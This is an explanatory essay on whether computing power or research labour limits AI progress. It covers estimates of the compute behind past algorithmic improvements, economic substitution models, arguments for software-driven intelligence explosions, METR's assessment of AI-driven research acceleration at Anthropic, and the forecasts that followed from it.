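With today's methods, a team in 2009 might have trained something like GPT-3 on the Jaguar supercomputer. Nobody knew those methods then, and researchers found most of them by running experiments, which also take computing power. Suppose one gaming card could train an AGI in a week with the right design, but researchers would have to try 10,000 designs to find it. The search would take nearly 200 years on one card, or a week on 10,000 cards.

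Researchers can save compute by testing designs on small models, but some of the best designs look ordinary at that size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM is about sixfold in very small training runs and several thousandfold in large ones.

### What past breakthroughs cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the computing behind 36 pretraining improvements used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations needed to train the models in the paper that introduced it. The totals are often tiny. The last column below shows how long one gaming graphics card would take to do the same number of operations at its full rated speed.

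| Improvement | What it does | Published experiments (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 3 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a network look back at every earlier token | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 14 hours |
| AdamW (2018) | Adapts the size of each weight's adjustments | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales the numbers between layers more cheaply | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
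| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with fewer trips to memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 9 days |

A quarter of the 36 improvements took almost no operations to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check that the results are as good without training a whole model. Developing them can still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads the training of one model across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s because researchers couldn't test it on one chip.

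Barnett also asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. A limit of eight H100s, or of the number of operations used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half. The true share is probably lower, since researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries.

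These figures support Sutskever's view that a lab can find important ideas with modest compute, but they probably understate how much is needed. They exclude failed experiments, earlier research that an improvement built on, and most of the later work that showed it still helped in large models. They also exclude whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have discovered and kept secret.

The computing power needed to develop new ideas is also rising. Among improvements that took significant computing, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold, but computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical improvement would take 10²⁴ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in minutes but which is far too much for a gaming card.

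### How much compute labs spend on experiments

Companies' budgets give a better idea of how much compute the failures use. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and training compute in 2024 for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models, are similar.

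If the same split applied to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have used about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments. Running at 20% of its rated speed, Colossus 2 would take nearly three weeks to do the final run and another five and a half months to do the experiments. A company could therefore own enough hardware to train a model but still take far too long to work out how to train it.

OpenAI could in principle have used all of this compute for a single run ten times as large. It evidently expected to gain more from experiments, which suggests that good ideas were scarce. The choice also suggests that finding them takes compute, because the company would have had little reason to use so much on the search if researchers could find them just by thinking. OpenAI may also have decided against the larger run partly because it would have taken too long or because the company wanted to fix problems first.

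### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Suppose a lab's compute stays the same but it gets many more researchers, perhaps because AI can now do their job. They could choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. They could also end up waiting in a queue for the same chips. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula is:

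research output = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

K is research compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, one unit of labour gives one unit of output.

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L). More labour shrinks the second term towards zero but can't change the first, so output never rises above 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5√L)². With 100 times the labour, this is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

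At σ = 1 the formula turns into K^a × L^(1−a), which here is the square root of L.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds research back no matter how many researchers there are, whereas enough researchers can make up for any shortage if σ is 1 or higher. A modest increase in labour is weak evidence about which case applies, because the columns differ far less at 10 units of labour than at 10,000.

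In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A lab that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher. They used the size of that response to estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use about 28% more compute per researcher.

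They then assumed instead that research progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest model. A lab with ten times as much compute can't run more of these experiments if its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

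The results differ because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. In both versions, wages make up a shrinking share of research spending. Compute got cheaper, so spending a larger share on it suggests that labs are replacing researchers with compute. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Spending a larger share on these experiments as they get more expensive suggests that labs can't replace them with researchers.

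The second assumption seems more realistic, since some methods show their value only at scale, but the data are poorly suited to testing it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. That is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed, although The Information may have counted some experimental runs as training.

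As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, a fixed ratio also means the number of large experiments never changes, which makes it very hard to measure how labs respond to having more or fewer of them. Once their second calculation allows for training compute, wages and chip prices can explain only the number of staff. With 27 data points, neither estimate of σ is reliable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest better tests. A company could randomly give some teams more compute and others more labour. More cheaply, it could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

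### Davidson's argument for software alone

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's forecasting model in 2023, has since argued that software alone could drive very rapid progress, a possibility he and Daniel Eth examined in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. In their argument, if AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better methods would let the same chips run more of these AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which would then find even better methods. Because this needs no new chips, progress wouldn't have to wait for new factories or data centres.

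New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of methods doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes methods 2^1.5 = 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, more than the doubling that produced the improvement, so the next round goes faster. If r is 0.7, methods become only 1.6 times as efficient, and progress gradually slows.

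*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Those values would be high enough, but they come from limited data and simplified models. The paper describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

According to Whitfill and Wu, values of r like these are enough for runaway progress if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, whatever r is. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

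Progress may also be limited by research tasks that still require people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies this limit and sets aside limits on experimental compute. More efficient AI can do more of the tasks that AI has already mastered, but AI has to become more capable to reduce the number left for people.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Their calculation goes roughly like this:

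1. Methods and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of methods has taken about one doubling of effort.
2. Doubling the efficiency of methods raises a model's ECI by about 4.5 points.
3. For the next doubling to come at least as quickly, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity. That works out at about 15% a point.

Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

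This calculation treats better methods as a full substitute for training compute. The paper also considers an extreme alternative, in which better methods stop helping until compute catches up. In that case, automated research on a fixed set of chips would produce one burst of progress and then stall, unless the AI researchers turned to methods that suit small training runs.

So far, AI agents seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR had AI agents try to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per attempt. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may do best at work that is easy to check, and some of that work has limited room for improvement.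 If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI might be worse at finding a method that lets models learn efficiently in new situations, which is closer to what Sutskever and Sutton think is missing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about AI researchers inside a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

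METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

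The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

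Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows things that would help even competitors with plenty of chips, which is some evidence that ideas are scarce.

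### Was it the AI or the chips?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But training compute isn't the same as research compute, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the second matters more. If AI lets researchers write and launch more experiments, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to run those experiments on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

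software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is the σ = 1 case with a slightly larger weight on labour. If AI doubles effective labour and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If research compute also doubles, progress is twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

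Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Research compute was also growing before October 2025, so only a faster rate of growth could help explain the acceleration. The argument is still plausible, because Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. A few years of these figures would help settle the question.

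AI systems that do research also need chips to run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Using more AI labour therefore leaves less compute for experiments unless the company buys more compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly forecasts that AI could eventually design its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

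The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that a shortage of research labour had been holding progress back, at least in part. It doesn't show that more labour could have produced the same result with a fixed number of chips, and it is too small to determine σ. In the earlier example, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI with no extra research compute would take 2.6 times as much labour if σ is 2, and 5.7 times as much if σ is 0.5. Both increases are believable. A threefold speed-up with fixed research compute would be much stronger evidence that labour can replace compute, because it would be impossible in the σ = 0.5 example.

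A clearer test may come within a few years, when Epoch AI expects the leading companies to control a much larger share of the world's chips. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as chip makers can supply it. If their progress kept accelerating anyway, Davidson's argument would look much stronger.

The distinction also affects policy. Tadepalli thinks the importance of research compute strengthens the case for restricting it, but Barnett found that only very tight limits would have prevented most past discoveries. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best earlier sustained rate and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than more compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently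 meet" this threshold, but Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

METR's findings had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was making progress at 1.7 times its historical rate, which is about 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast.

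All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could keep only one. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, previously gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

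The group used several methods, some very simple, to estimate when a superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, while extending the trend in workers' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the speed-up in May must also have been only 1.2-fold, because fewer of the very fast cases fit.

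The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report influenced the forecast more than anything else did. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution falls from 1.7-fold to less than about 1.4-fold. The dates that depend on AI speeding up its own development would then probably be later. The straight-line forecast would change less, since it depends only on the recent pace continuing, but that pace may depend on Anthropic adding research compute as quickly as before.
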